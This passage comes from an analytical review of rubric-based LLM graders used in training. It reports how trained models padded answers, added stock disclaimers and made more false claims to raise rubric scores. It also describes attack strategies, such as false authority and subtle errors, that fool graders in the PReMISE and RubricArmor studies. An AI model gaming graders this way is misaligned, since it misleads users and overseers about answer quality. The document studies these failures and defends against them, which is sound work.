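| Wrong level of detail: a related concept | 8.3% | Warns that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding | "Ibuprofen can upset the stomach." |
| Wrong level of detail: topic only | 21.1% | Explains how ibuprofen affects platelets | "Some painkillers affect the blood." |

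The three main types account for 36.0%, 34.6% and 29.4% of the false credits. Two of the subtype shares, 3.1% and 8.3%, were calculated by subtraction.

The grading prompt forbids the largest subtype most clearly, since the prompt requires an answer to meet every part of a criterion. An ambiguity may contribute, because the prompt's exception for lists of examples also covers lists that begin with "including". In the criterion "Explains the treatment, including the dose and duration", the author probably wants both details, but the prompt lets the grader accept one.

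The types also overlap, so the percentages are less precise than they appear. If the criterion is "Recommends paracetamol and explains why", an answer that leaves out the explanation could count either as partly meeting a compound criterion or as making a claim without support. One published description of a missing part concerns an answer that never distinguished between two categories, which could equally belong to the second type, which covers missing contrasts.

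Language models did all the sorting. For each false credit, GPT-5.4 received the criterion, the training grader's explanation and the panel's three explanations, but not the answer itself. It had to write one sentence on which requirement the training grader had failed to enforce, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then assigned the sentence to a subtype. Because the instructions assumed that the training grader was wrong, any mistake by the panel would also have been counted as a failure by the training grader.

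### Why the mix barely changes

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but each type of false credit made up nearly the same share for both models. These shares were also stable across the two subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect fundamental limitations of checking answers against rubrics, not weaknesses of a particular model.

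The pattern has at least two other possible explanations. Both graders used the same rubrics, and both trained models started from the same Qwen model. The graders may therefore have faced similar near misses, with similar numbers of two-part criteria and of answers that stay on topic without making the required claim. If a weaker grader accepts a larger share of every kind of near miss, it gives more false credits but the mix stays the same. The mix would then reflect the rubrics and answers, and could change with a different set of rubrics.

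The sorting method may also have hidden differences between the graders. GPT-5.4 had to remove everything specific to the subject from its descriptions, and the smaller model then chose from a short list of general failures. Two graders with different weaknesses could look alike after both steps. A better test would give both graders the same answers and have people sort the false credits with the answers in front of them.

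Grader strength clearly affects the amount of false credit, and training may increase that effect. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini gave about two to four times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, compared with seven times during training. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts all credits that the panel's majority rejected and the second counts only new credits that the whole panel rejected. But one would expect the difference to grow if the model trained with the weak grader learns to write answers that this grader overrates.

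### Splitting compound criteria

The obvious remedy for compound criteria is to split them. For example, the five-point criterion about the seasons, which requires both the angle of the sunlight and the length of the day, could become two criteria worth 2.5 points each.

| Rubric and grader | Answer with both points | Answer with only the Sun's height | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion, strict grader | 5 | 0 | 5 |
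| One criterion, lenient grader | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Two criteria, either grader | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last row assumes that the lenient grader doesn't infer the missing point. In that case, splitting the criterion removes the false credit and restores a difference between the two answers. According to *MetaRubric* (2026), training without that difference can reinforce generic statements instead of the required information.

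With a strict grader, however, splitting raises the score of the half-complete answer and halves the advantage of the complete one. This may be fair, since the half-complete answer supplied half the content. But if both parts are needed, as when an answer must give both a drug and a safe dose, half the credit may be too much.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) tests how splitting criteria affects scores. Dixit and Hosseini took criteria from HealthBench Professional that listed several requirements, gave each requirement an equal share of the points, and had the same grader mark the same answers again. Splitting criteria that asked for "all of the following" raised the scores of all six models they compared, by 1.3 to 2.7 points out of 100. One run gained 18.9 points when only conversations with such a criterion were counted. The increases come from partial credit, which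 the original criteria did not allow.

Splitting had the opposite effect on criteria that asked for "at least one of the following". One item was enough for full credit before the split but earned only a fraction afterwards, and the six models' scores fell by 2.4 to 4.5 points. A rubric author who asks for one example out of five presumably doesn't want to penalise an answer that gives one, so these criteria are better left whole. The ranking of the models stayed the same after all the splits. Dixit and Hosseini measured changes in scores without establishing which grades were right, so their results don't show how much splitting reduces false credit.

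Identifying which criteria to split is also difficult. Five models flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of the benchmark's criteria as bundling several requirements, and they often flagged different ones. They agreed much more closely when grading answers.

Even perfect splitting of criteria would probably leave about half of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found. It could help where a part is missing (32.9%) and perhaps where a claim lacks support (16.6%), since a rubric can list the claim and its reason separately. It would do little where the grader infers a claim the answer doesn't state, because "States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding" is already a single requirement. It also wouldn't stop a grader from accepting an upset stomach as stomach bleeding. "Lists at least three signs of bleeding" is hard to split without naming the three signs, which would penalise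 an answer that gives three others.

Splitting compound criteria could change the type of some false credit rather than remove it. A lenient grader that overlooks a missing explanation when grading a compound criterion may infer the explanation when a separate criterion requires it. Mahmoud and colleagues did not repeat their training with split criteria, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

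Graders make many mistakes even with single requirements. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with answers that met every criterion in an expert's rubric and made small edits so that each answer violated exactly one. The criteria were already single requirements, and the graders judged each one independently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged only the violated criterion in 26.8% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 33.9%.

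These figures understate the graders' accuracy on individual criteria, because one wrong verdict makes the whole rubric count as wrong. If a rubric has ten criteria and errors are independent, a grader that gets 88% of its verdicts right will get all ten right only about 28% of the time. The errors also include criteria that the grader wrongly rejected, so the figures don't measure false credit alone.

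Splitting can also remove useful context. When Qian and colleagues told the graders which broader aspect of the answer each criterion belonged to, accuracy on these cases rose by 3.9 points for DeepSeek and 3.3 for Llama. A criterion such as "Mentions the dose" may be clearer if the grader is told it belongs to a section on preventing an overdose.

Replacing a broad criterion with more specific ones may do more to stop answers from getting credit just for being on topic. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* splits a criterion this way whenever more than two of eight sample answers meet it. With GPT-4o as the grader, the full method reached 73.3% accuracy on a set of difficult comparisons between answers, up from 55.6% with no rubric. An ordinary rubric generated with sample answers in view reached 66.8%, and splitting and filtering its criteria raised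 this to 70.0% when all criteria had equal weight. Across two graders and two benchmarks, splitting and filtering added between 2.3 and 6.5 points. Filtering removes misleading and redundant criteria, so splitting may account for only part of the improvement.

### The missing holistic comparison

Mahmoud and colleagues did not run a holistic grader in this part of their study. Rubric-free graders appear later in the paper, where they often disagree with rubric-based graders about which model is better. A holistic grader returns no verdicts on individual criteria, so it can't give false credit for meeting one. A fair comparison would need pairs of complete and superficial answers, and measure how often each format gives the superficial answer too high a grade.

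The closest evidence is Zhang's comparison of a holistic prompt with a similarly detailed one that splits the answer into claims. On the two question sets where the label depends on completeness, every grader was more accurate with the holistic prompt. Zhang concludes that what a grader should split depends on what the label measures. A rubric splits the requirements rather than the answer, so this result doesn't show that a holistic grader would resist superficial answers better than a rubric-guided one. The answers in Zhang's comparison also didn't come from a model trained against a grader, whereas the models in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs had thousands of chances to learn which hints the grader would accept.

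## Confident wrong content

A confidently wrong answer can cover everything the question asks for and still mislead the reader, because some of its statements are false. A list of what an answer should contain works well for finding the omissions in a superficial answer, but how well it works for finding false statements depends on the wording of the criteria and on what the grader knows.

### How a false claim keeps its marks

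A false claim does not lower an answer's score if no criterion in the rubric covers it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

A false claim can also earn marks if a criterion names a topic without giving the right answer. In another of their examples, a rubric requires a definition of convergence, and an answer with a wrong definition passes. Similarly, "Summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun" would meet the criterion "Explains what causes the seasons", because it is an explanation, although a false one.

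The usual remedy is to state the correct fact in the criterion. The authoring guidelines of *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, reject "Calculates the length of side AB" in favour of a version that gives the length as 12 metres. The writing tips in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* also warn against rubrics made up entirely of criteria like "the response mentions A".

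An answer that misuses a fact can meet even a criterion that contains that fact. One example is the answer "The tilt of the Earth's axis brings one hemisphere closer to the Sun, so it has summer while the other has winter." It names the tilt as the cause and states that the hemispheres have opposite seasons, which earns 8 of the 20 points in the worked example. But its mechanism is wrong, because the difference in distance is far too small to cause the seasons.

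The criterion "Contains a false statement" covers every claim, including ones the rubric's author never thought of, but only a grader that knows the facts can apply it. Gunjal and colleagues recommend negative criteria for common or dangerous errors, but they also want each criterion to be gradable without specialist knowledge. Unlike a ban on all false statements, a criterion against one particular misconception can satisfy both demands.

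A holistic grader can mark down an answer that puts Paris in Asia without a specific criterion, but only if it has the relevant knowledge. It may lack that knowledge in a specialist subject, where a rubric-guided grader has an advantage if the rubric supplies the correct value. Fluent writing may also sway a holistic grader, as padded answers did to a small extent in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

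### Opposite preferences from the same graders

Mahmoud and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two formats. They compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong grader to answers from the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three models in the reference panel judged the answers both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

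Both formats produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these (70.4%), the graders chose the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. The reverse happened on only eight prompts.

The rubric-free graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column of the table shows the changes on HealthBench, where Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison.

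| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three graders rated the trained model's responses as more complete but less factually correct than the untrained model's. But conciseness ratings fell more than three times as much as factual correctness ratings, so the preference for the untrained model may be due more to padding than to false claims, though the ratings can't show which mattered more.

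Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, fell more when the training grader was weak. It fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively in science. The strong grader removed more than half of the decline in both domains, and Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from what the rubrics leave out.

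### What the rubrics paid for

The researchers used a language model to sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what each one checks. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require correctness or the lack of a fault, carried 8.6%.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
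|---|---|---|---|
| A specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The 90.2% figure overstates how poorly the rubrics detect false claims. Half of the total weight is on specific assertions, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A wrong statement about plasma volume shouldn't meet that criterion. Only the criteria for lists and topic mentions, which carry 21.2% of the weight, leave much room for a false claim to earn credit. The greater problem with these rubrics is probably that extra false claims lower the score so little.

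The gains fit this reading. Among the criteria about facts, those that require a specific assertion improved least, and those that require mentioning a topic improved most. Criteria for safety disclaimers had the largest gain overall, 34.9 percentage points, yet the rubric-free graders rated the trained model's answers slightly less safe. An answer can meet a disclaimer criterion with a stock sentence about consulting a doctor.

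After training, the panel marked the criteria for verified correctness as met slightly more often, even though its rubric-free ratings for factual correctness fell. The yes/no verdict may explain the difference. If a criterion requires that an answer contain no medically incorrect statement, one error fails it and further errors don't change the verdict. The untrained model already failed nearly two-thirds of the weight on such criteria, so more errors could lower its score on them only a little.

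### More claims and more false ones

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over the training run. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training and found that the number of false claims also grew.

They then compared each prompt with its own average over the eight points. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between prompts would have hidden the pattern, because hard questions have both low rubric scores and many errors. Within prompts, the share of presence-based criteria met correlated at 0.44 with the number of claims, 0.20 with the number of false claims, and −0.01 with the error rate (the share of claims that are false).

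The answers that met more criteria made more claims, and about the same proportion of those claims were false. If an answer grows from 10 claims with one false to 30 claims with three false, its error rate is still 10%, but a patient could now act on three false statements instead of one.

The rubric-free rating scale counts errors in the same way. An answer gets about 5 for factual correctness if it has one or two false claims, 3 if it has three or four, and 1 if it has five or more. One would expect the fall from 4.85 to 4.00 if answers got longer and the error rate stayed the same, so it doesn't show that training made the model more prone to factual errors.

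### How far the reversal supports holistic grading

The comparison is uneven because the model learned from the rubrics and never from the rubric-free graders. Each score reflects the answer's quality plus an error specific to the grading method. Training raises the rubric score partly by improving quality and partly by finding errors that favour the model. Any second measure that doesn't share those errors will show a smaller gain. If the model had trained against a rubric-free grader, the problem might well have shown up in the rubric scores instead.

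This argument predicts a smaller gain in the rubric-free scores, but they fell. So training must have either made the answers worse or increased something that rubric-free graders penalize regardless of quality.

The second explanation is plausible because the instructions for rubric-free grading prime the graders to look for false claims. Two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance, also count against padding. A grader asked only for a score from 1 to 10 might have preferred the longer answers. The result supports these particular instructions more than it supports holistic grading in general.

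Mahmoud and colleagues used the expert labels to check the panel's verdicts on single criteria, which provides little evidence of how well its overall ratings match a doctor's view of which answer is better. The rubric-free graders also had no reference answer, so they could count only the errors they recognised.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link to presence-based criteria as correlational. Comparing each prompt with itself removes the effect of prompt difficulty but not the effect of training time. Length, number of claims and rubric scores all rose during training, and quantities that rise together will correlate even if none of them causes another. A better test would be to train two models with the same settings and change only the share of absence-based criteria.

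HealthBench seems at first to offer such a test, because absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of its weight. The reversal was weaker there. Rubric-based graders preferred the trained model on 67.8% of the prompts with clear winners, and rubric-free graders preferred the untrained one on 56.7%. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker reversal consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics.

The balance could explain the rubric-based figure, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less. The rubric-free graders worked without HealthBench's rubrics, and the model hadn't trained on them. Answer length is a more likely reason, because answers grew only 1.7 times longer on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts.

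### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang and colleagues try to find the gaps in a rubric before a model can exploit them. In their method, RubricArmor, one model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. The attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds pass without an accepted revision.

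The repair adds a check on the extra fact in the answer about Paris, and it adds the correct meaning of convergence to the criterion for that definition.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, where the better answer should score higher. Average accuracy was 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics, 74.0% with the best competing method and 77.1% with RubricArmor. The number of criteria hardly changed (on one group of sets it rose from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric), so the gain came mainly from better criteria. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric evidently helps much less than showing it a bad answer that passes.

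The repair depends on the models' knowledge. If a quality judge treats a false claim as correct, it won't report a defect, and the rubric won't change. On JudgeBench, one of the three sources of the paired answers, a repaired rubric by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 73.6%, while unrepaired rubrics by DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 reached 83.5% and 85.4%.

Repaired rubrics also worked better in training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model Mahmoud and colleagues used, on 2,000 everyday queries. GPT-4.1 then judged its answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat a baseline's. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.9% to 30.2% after training with unrepaired rubrics and to 33.6% with repaired ones.

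Training on ordinary generated rubrics therefore doesn't always make answers do worse when a grader compares them as a whole. The subjects, rubrics and instructions all differed from those in the medical run, and any of them could explain the different result. Win rates also don't show whether the model made fewer false claims.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) screen new criteria by asking whether an answer could meet the criterion and still be wrong about the central point. If it could, they recommend dropping the criterion or giving it the lowest weight, 1, compared with 5 for a critical criterion. In the worked example, "States that the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons" would lose most of its weight, because an answer that gives the wrong mechanism can still meet it.

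The instructions also include a check for whether a correct answer could fail the criterion by using a different approach. Another check covers criteria that require specific numbers, names or citations. If the answering model can't get these from the question, reasoning or common knowledge, it may invent them, and a grader that checks only whether they are present will reward the invention. Tkachenko and colleagues either skip such a criterion or rewrite it so that an answer can pass by acknowledging that the information is missing.

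They measured how closely a rubric's ranking of eight models' answers matched an expert rubric's ranking. The rank correlation, averaged over four benchmarks, was 0.364 for the first selected rubric. The correlation rose from 0.362 to 0.388 at the step that includes these questions, the largest gain of any step in the first round. After two full rounds it was 0.428, versus 0.393 for the method from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*.

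That step may have improved coverage more than it improved the detection of false claims. It starts from a deliberately weak answer, written using a prompt that favours omissions, vagueness and shallow reasoning, and discourages obvious factual errors unless the rubric would miss them. A reviewer then lists what is missing from the answer. The expert rubrics used for comparison can have the same imbalance, since presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight on HealthBench, one of the four benchmarks. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't test their screening question on its own, or on answers with planted falsehoods.

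### Rubrics that demand a false claim

Some generated rubrics require a false claim rather than just overlooking one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks in which the question calls for a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. The honest answer explains why the documents can't settle the question.

One task asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, stated as a single percentage without hedging. The documents report no trials of whether it prevents infection, and only very uncertain evidence for patients already in hospital. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave 20 of its 100 points for stating a preventive probability of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed, and another 30 for giving a number and avoiding hedges. An answer that confidently stated 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

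In the full experiment, eleven models each wrote rubrics from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 saw each rubric and wrote an attacking answer to score as high as possible on it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this answer and a fixed honest one. Opus 5 then checked the attacking answer against a certificate, a written record of which claims the documents do and don't permit. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacking answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one.

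| Source of the rubric | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| One generic rubric for all tasks | not tested | 64% |
| The certificate rewritten as a rubric | not tested | 0% |

The results on the 150 tasks are fairer than those on the hard tasks, because Qin and colleagues chose the hard tasks from those that at least two of three reference models had already failed. On the 150, nearly all the failures came from two kinds of task. Rubrics written by three Claude models failed on 52–60% of the tasks with too little evidence and 16–24% of those with conflicting sources, but on none of those with a false premise. Rubric writers apparently detect contradictions more easily than gaps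 in the evidence.

The result also depends on which draft of the rubric is used. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks some drafts were exploitable and others weren't. Repeated grading with one draft won't average out this noise, because it comes from writing the rubric.

A one-sentence instruction to handle the evidence faithfully lowered the rates on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was nominally significant, with no correction for the three comparisons. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the new rubrics gave refusals too much credit.

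The rubrics did much better without an attacker. For each of 18 hard tasks, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers, and the one that scored highest on Opus's rubric was selected. The selected answer violated the certificate on five tasks (27.8%), compared with an expected 44.4% for a random choice. Those five tasks had no honest answer to select, and the selected answer was honest on the other 13. A rubric with a dangerous gap can still be useful for choosing among ordinary answers.

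The study had no holistic grader. The generic rubric is a poor substitute for one because it rewards decisive, well-cited answers and penalises hedging, even though honest answers to this task must express doubt. The certificate's perfect result is also partly built in, since the same certificate defined both the rubric and the violations.

### Checking the answer's own claims

In a separate claim check, a model would list the answer's factual claims and test each one against a reliable source. This would catch the claim that Paris is in Asia even if the rubric had no criterion about continents. Zhang's candidate-side prompt, which works in a similar way, had a small advantage on TruthfulQA but missed many omissions on ASQA, so a claim check would have to be used alongside the rubric.

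The effect of such a check depends on whether it penalizes the rate of false claims or their number. If an answer contains ten claims and one is false, the model can halve its error rate by adding ten trivial truths. In the medical run, the error rate had almost no relation to the share of presence-based criteria met, so penalizing the rate might have done little to restrain the longer answers. Penalizing the number of false claims would have discouraged longer answers, but it could also have taught the model to say as little as possible. The rubric's positive criteria would then have had to keep the answers complete.

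The check's reliability also depends on the model that makes it. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores fixed, and changed only the model that compared the answers with the certificates. The share of rubrics judged exploited was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The models differed this much even though all three are strong and each had a written list of the claims that the documents didn't support. Gemini and GPT flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged, plus 15 and 19 more, respectively.

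Nobody knows which of the three was most accurate. Opus may have missed violations, or the others may have applied the certificates too strictly. In training, a checker that is too lenient would let false claims through, and one that is too strict would punish honest answers. Checking claims in an open medical answer without a certificate is presumably harder.

### A holistic veto

A holistic veto would let a grader reject an answer no matter how many criteria it meets. If R is the rubric score and V is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for a rejected one, the final score is R × V. The certificate rubrics have a similar rule that sets the score to zero for any unsupported claim. But those rubrics list the forbidden claims in advance, while a grader using a holistic veto would have to recognise them without a list.

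In the worked example, the complete answer with the wrong date for the Earth's closest approach to the Sun loses 5 of its 20 points, but a veto for false claims could take all 20. That penalty would be absurd for one wrong date but reasonable for an answer that recommends a lethal dose. A grader with no criteria can and should make that distinction, but it may not do so consistently.

The veto makes the score noisier again. Suppose a good answer has a rubric score of 0.8 and the grader wrongly vetoes it 10% of the time. The veto alone gives the final score a standard deviation of 0.24, two and a half times the 0.095 calculated earlier for a ten-criterion checklist with the same error rate. Taking the majority of three independent calls would reduce wrongful vetoes to 2.8% and the standard deviation to 0.13. Deducting points instead of giving a zero would reduce the noise further, but it would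 also penalize serious falsehoods less.

In the medical comparison, the rubric-free graders rejected the rubric's choice on most prompts, which suggests that a veto would have applied often. The comparison can't show that the veto would have kept working, because those graders judged a model that had not been trained against them. Once the veto is part of the reward, the model trains against it too, and would be rewarded for a confident tone that hides an error from the grader. RubricArmor limits this exposure by using its quality judge only while the rubric is being written. This keeps the policy from adapting to the judge, but it also means the judge can't flag anything new that the policy learns to do.

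## Whether written criteria give an attacker a better target

A rubric lists what earns marks. An attacker who reads "Supports each claim with evidence" knows to add citations, and may find that invented ones earn as many marks as real ones. Precise criteria help graders agree, but they may also help an attacker work out what to fake.

Targetability is how much an attacker gains by fitting an answer to the grading standard. Measuring it takes two attacks on the same grader, a tailored one written for the standard and a generic one that just makes a poor answer look impressive. In terms of the grader's susceptibility to each,

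targetability = susceptibility to the tailored attack − susceptibility to the generic attack

If a grader gives eight out of ten to anything with headings and a confident tone, it is easy to fool, but an attacker gains nothing by studying the grading standard.

### Specific or vague, disclosed or hidden

How useful a grading standard is to an attacker depends on how specific it is and whether the attacker can read it. Suppose a student who knows nothing about astronomy has to explain the seasons to an LLM grader and is willing to bluff. The grader uses either a detailed rubric or a single vague instruction, and the student may or may not see it.

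| Standard | The student can read it | The student can't read it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific: a list of required points | Knows every point to state or fake | Has to guess the points from the question |
| Vague: "Judge how well the answer explains the seasons" | Learns almost nothing new | Is in nearly the same position |

A student who sees the rubric from the worked example can copy "The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons" from the first criterion. This raises the score, and the answer now deserves the points because the sentence is true and meets the criterion. Copying would be cheating in an exam, where points should measure what the student knows, but it does no harm to a reader who only wants to know why January is cold.

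If the rubric also asked for evidence, the student could invent a source. That criterion describes a good answer without supplying the content, so it helps a bluffer more than it helps the reader. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria like this and the grader accepts a bluff 30% of the time. A student who has read all ten can bluff on each and expect a score of 0.30, while one who guesses four of them from the question can expect 0.12. Keeping the rubric secret would protect the grade less if the question gave away most of the criteria, or if the student could submit several answers and compare the scores.

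Hiding a vague grading instruction gives almost no protection, because a student could guess it. The student can still exploit the grader's biases, such as a preference for technical vocabulary, which anyone who has used similar graders may already know. Disclosing the criteria should therefore matter more when they are specific.

Almost no study varies whether the attacker can see the grading criteria. The closest evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, whose Opus rubrics worked better for choosing among answers written without access to the rubrics than against an attacker that had read them. But the two tests also used different instructions and measures of failure, so the difference in results can't be attributed to disclosure alone.

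Reading the criteria might also show an attacker which ones to concentrate on. Bagaria and colleagues found that classifiers given only a criterion's text could predict a small grader's verdicts well above chance, and they conclude that benchmarks should aim to remove this signal. Removing all of it would probably require criteria of equal difficulty, which is not a sensible goal for a rubric. They examined two sets of criteria, HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, and did not test whether an attacker could benefit from the predictions.

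### Attacking one criterion at a time

The most systematic attack on written criteria comes from Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*. They study reusable rubrics, whose criteria apply to many questions, and attack each criterion separately in three steps:

1. The attacker, Kimi-K2-Thinking, receives the criterion, a user's question and a good reference answer. It has to write a response that would score at least 7 on the criterion while violating its intent.
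2. The grader, DeepSeek-V3, scores the response on that criterion from 0 to 10.
3. If the score is 7 or higher, a verifier, Mistral-Large-3, decides whether the response earned it or exploited the criterion.

Each attack also uses one of six strategies: impressive formatting over thin content, irrelevant detail, false authority (such as invented studies), needless complexity, truth mixed with subtle errors, and vague hedging. Roy and colleagues planned 500 attacks per criterion. The result is the Verified Fool Rate (VFR):

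VFR = attacks that score at least 7 and that the verifier marks as exploiting ÷ all attacks

For example, if 300 of 500 attacks score at least 7 and the verifier marks 232 of those as exploiting, the VFR is 232 ÷ 500, or 0.464. The rate is low if the grader resists the attacks, but also if the attacker writes honest answers by mistake or the verifier fails to detect the exploit.

The verifier is only partly blind. Roy and colleagues describe it in one place as blind to the attack strategy and the grader's score, and in another as blind to the targeted rubric. But their published prompt includes the criterion and the fact that a grader gave the response 7 or more. The prompt omits the strategy and the grader's reasoning, but it does indicate that the response may have gamed a high score.

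The protocol has no generic attack for comparison. VFR therefore measures how susceptible a grader is to an attacker who has read the criterion, including any success the attacker could have had without reading it. All six strategies could work to some extent on any grader.

### Which criteria were easiest to exploit

Roy and colleagues attacked rubrics produced by six methods. AgentEval generates criteria from a description of the task, and the other five, including PReMISE itself, derive them from pairs of answers that people have compared. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha for three graders who compared the same pairs of ordinary responses on each criterion. Alpha measures agreement between graders and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

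| Source of the rubric | Example of what a criterion asks for | VFR | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | Respects an oven's limit of a 10-pound turkey | 0.297 | 0.319 |
| AgentEval | Accuracy | 0.330 | 0.582 |
| CritiQ | Coherence | 0.439 | 0.358 |
| PReMISE | Derives all claims from evidence or established mechanisms | 0.464 | 0.531 |
| AutoRule | Numbered steps and annotated examples | 0.502 | 0.513 |
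| Inverse CAI | A more detailed explanation | 0.517 | 0.558 |

PReMISE's criteria are operational, meaning they describe something concrete a grader can look for. Roy and colleagues argue that this is why attackers exploited them more often than AgentEval's four abstract criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance). An attacker facing the criterion about evidence knows to include what looks like evidence, such as citations and the names of mechanisms, without supporting the response's claims. They suggest that abstract criteria allow too many kinds of answer for an attacker to find a useful violation.

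The other rows fit this explanation poorly. Auto-Rubric has the most specific criteria and the lowest VFR. Roy and colleagues point out that its criteria apply to only 3% of prompts, measured on one of their four datasets. An attacker can hardly exploit a criterion about turkeys, for example, in an answer about computer code. The low VFR is therefore weak evidence of how well that criterion would resist an attack on a question about turkeys, the only kind of question anyone would use it for.

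Vague criteria can also be vulnerable to attack. Inverse CAI has the highest VFR, although it includes criteria as vague as "Provides a more detailed explanation." CritiQ's criteria are also broad, and attacks on them succeeded about a third more often than attacks on AgentEval's.

A better explanation may be whether a bad answer can actually have the quality that the criterion names. One of Inverse CAI's criteria favours a response that is "confident and direct in tone", which a confident falsehood meets. Inverse CAI's VFR was 0.687 on HH-RLHF, the dataset with that criterion. CritiQ's only criterion on that dataset was safety, which a useless answer can meet, and its VFR was 0.540. AgentEval's criteria include helpfulness and accuracy, which a useless or false answer lacks by definition. Testing this explanation would require the VFR of each criterion, sorted by whether the criterion concerns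 form or substance.

VFR therefore also combines two failures that Mahmoud and colleagues separate. The grader is at fault when invented evidence gets a high score, but the rubric is at fault when a false claim gets a high score for its confident tone.

### The verifier's own errors

Roy and colleagues checked the verifier on 42 high-scoring responses, 25 from attacks and 17 from ordinary models. Three people labelled each response, and the majority judged 19 to be exploits, all from attacks. In the other six attacks, the attacker had written a genuinely good answer.

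The verifier marked 22 responses as exploiting, and people agreed on 16 of them, a precision of 72.7%. It missed three exploits. With only 22 flagged responses, the 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 52% to 87%.

The verifier may raise false alarms more often for some sources than for others, which could distort the order of the sources as well as their rates. Roy and colleagues describe most of the false alarms as correct answers in a suspicious style, and the warning signs listed in the verifier's instructions include elaborate headers and tables, and jargon out of proportion to the question. Some of PReMISE's criteria require labelled tables, section headers or formal technical terms, so the verifier may mistake an answer that honestly meets one of these criteria for an attempt to game it.

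Uneven errors could explain much of the gap between the two sets of criteria. If the 72.7% precision held for PReMISE's criteria and every flag on AgentEval's were correct, the confirmed rates would be 0.337 and 0.330, almost the same. That assumption is extreme, but the check was too small to rule out a milder version of it.

### Agreement and exploitability

If precise criteria made graders agree and also helped attackers, sources with a higher alpha should have a higher VFR. The correlation across the six sources is 0.42, but it rises to 0.86 without AgentEval and falls to −0.13 without Auto-Rubric. Six sources can't establish a trade-off when removing one changes the correlation this much.

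AgentEval is the clearest exception, since it combines the highest agreement with the second-lowest VFR. The contrast is sharper in the HH-RLHF dataset, where graders agreed almost equally well on the AgentEval and Inverse CAI criteria (alphas of 0.811 and 0.805), but the Inverse CAI criteria were more than twice as easy to exploit, with a VFR of 0.687 compared with 0.295 for AgentEval.

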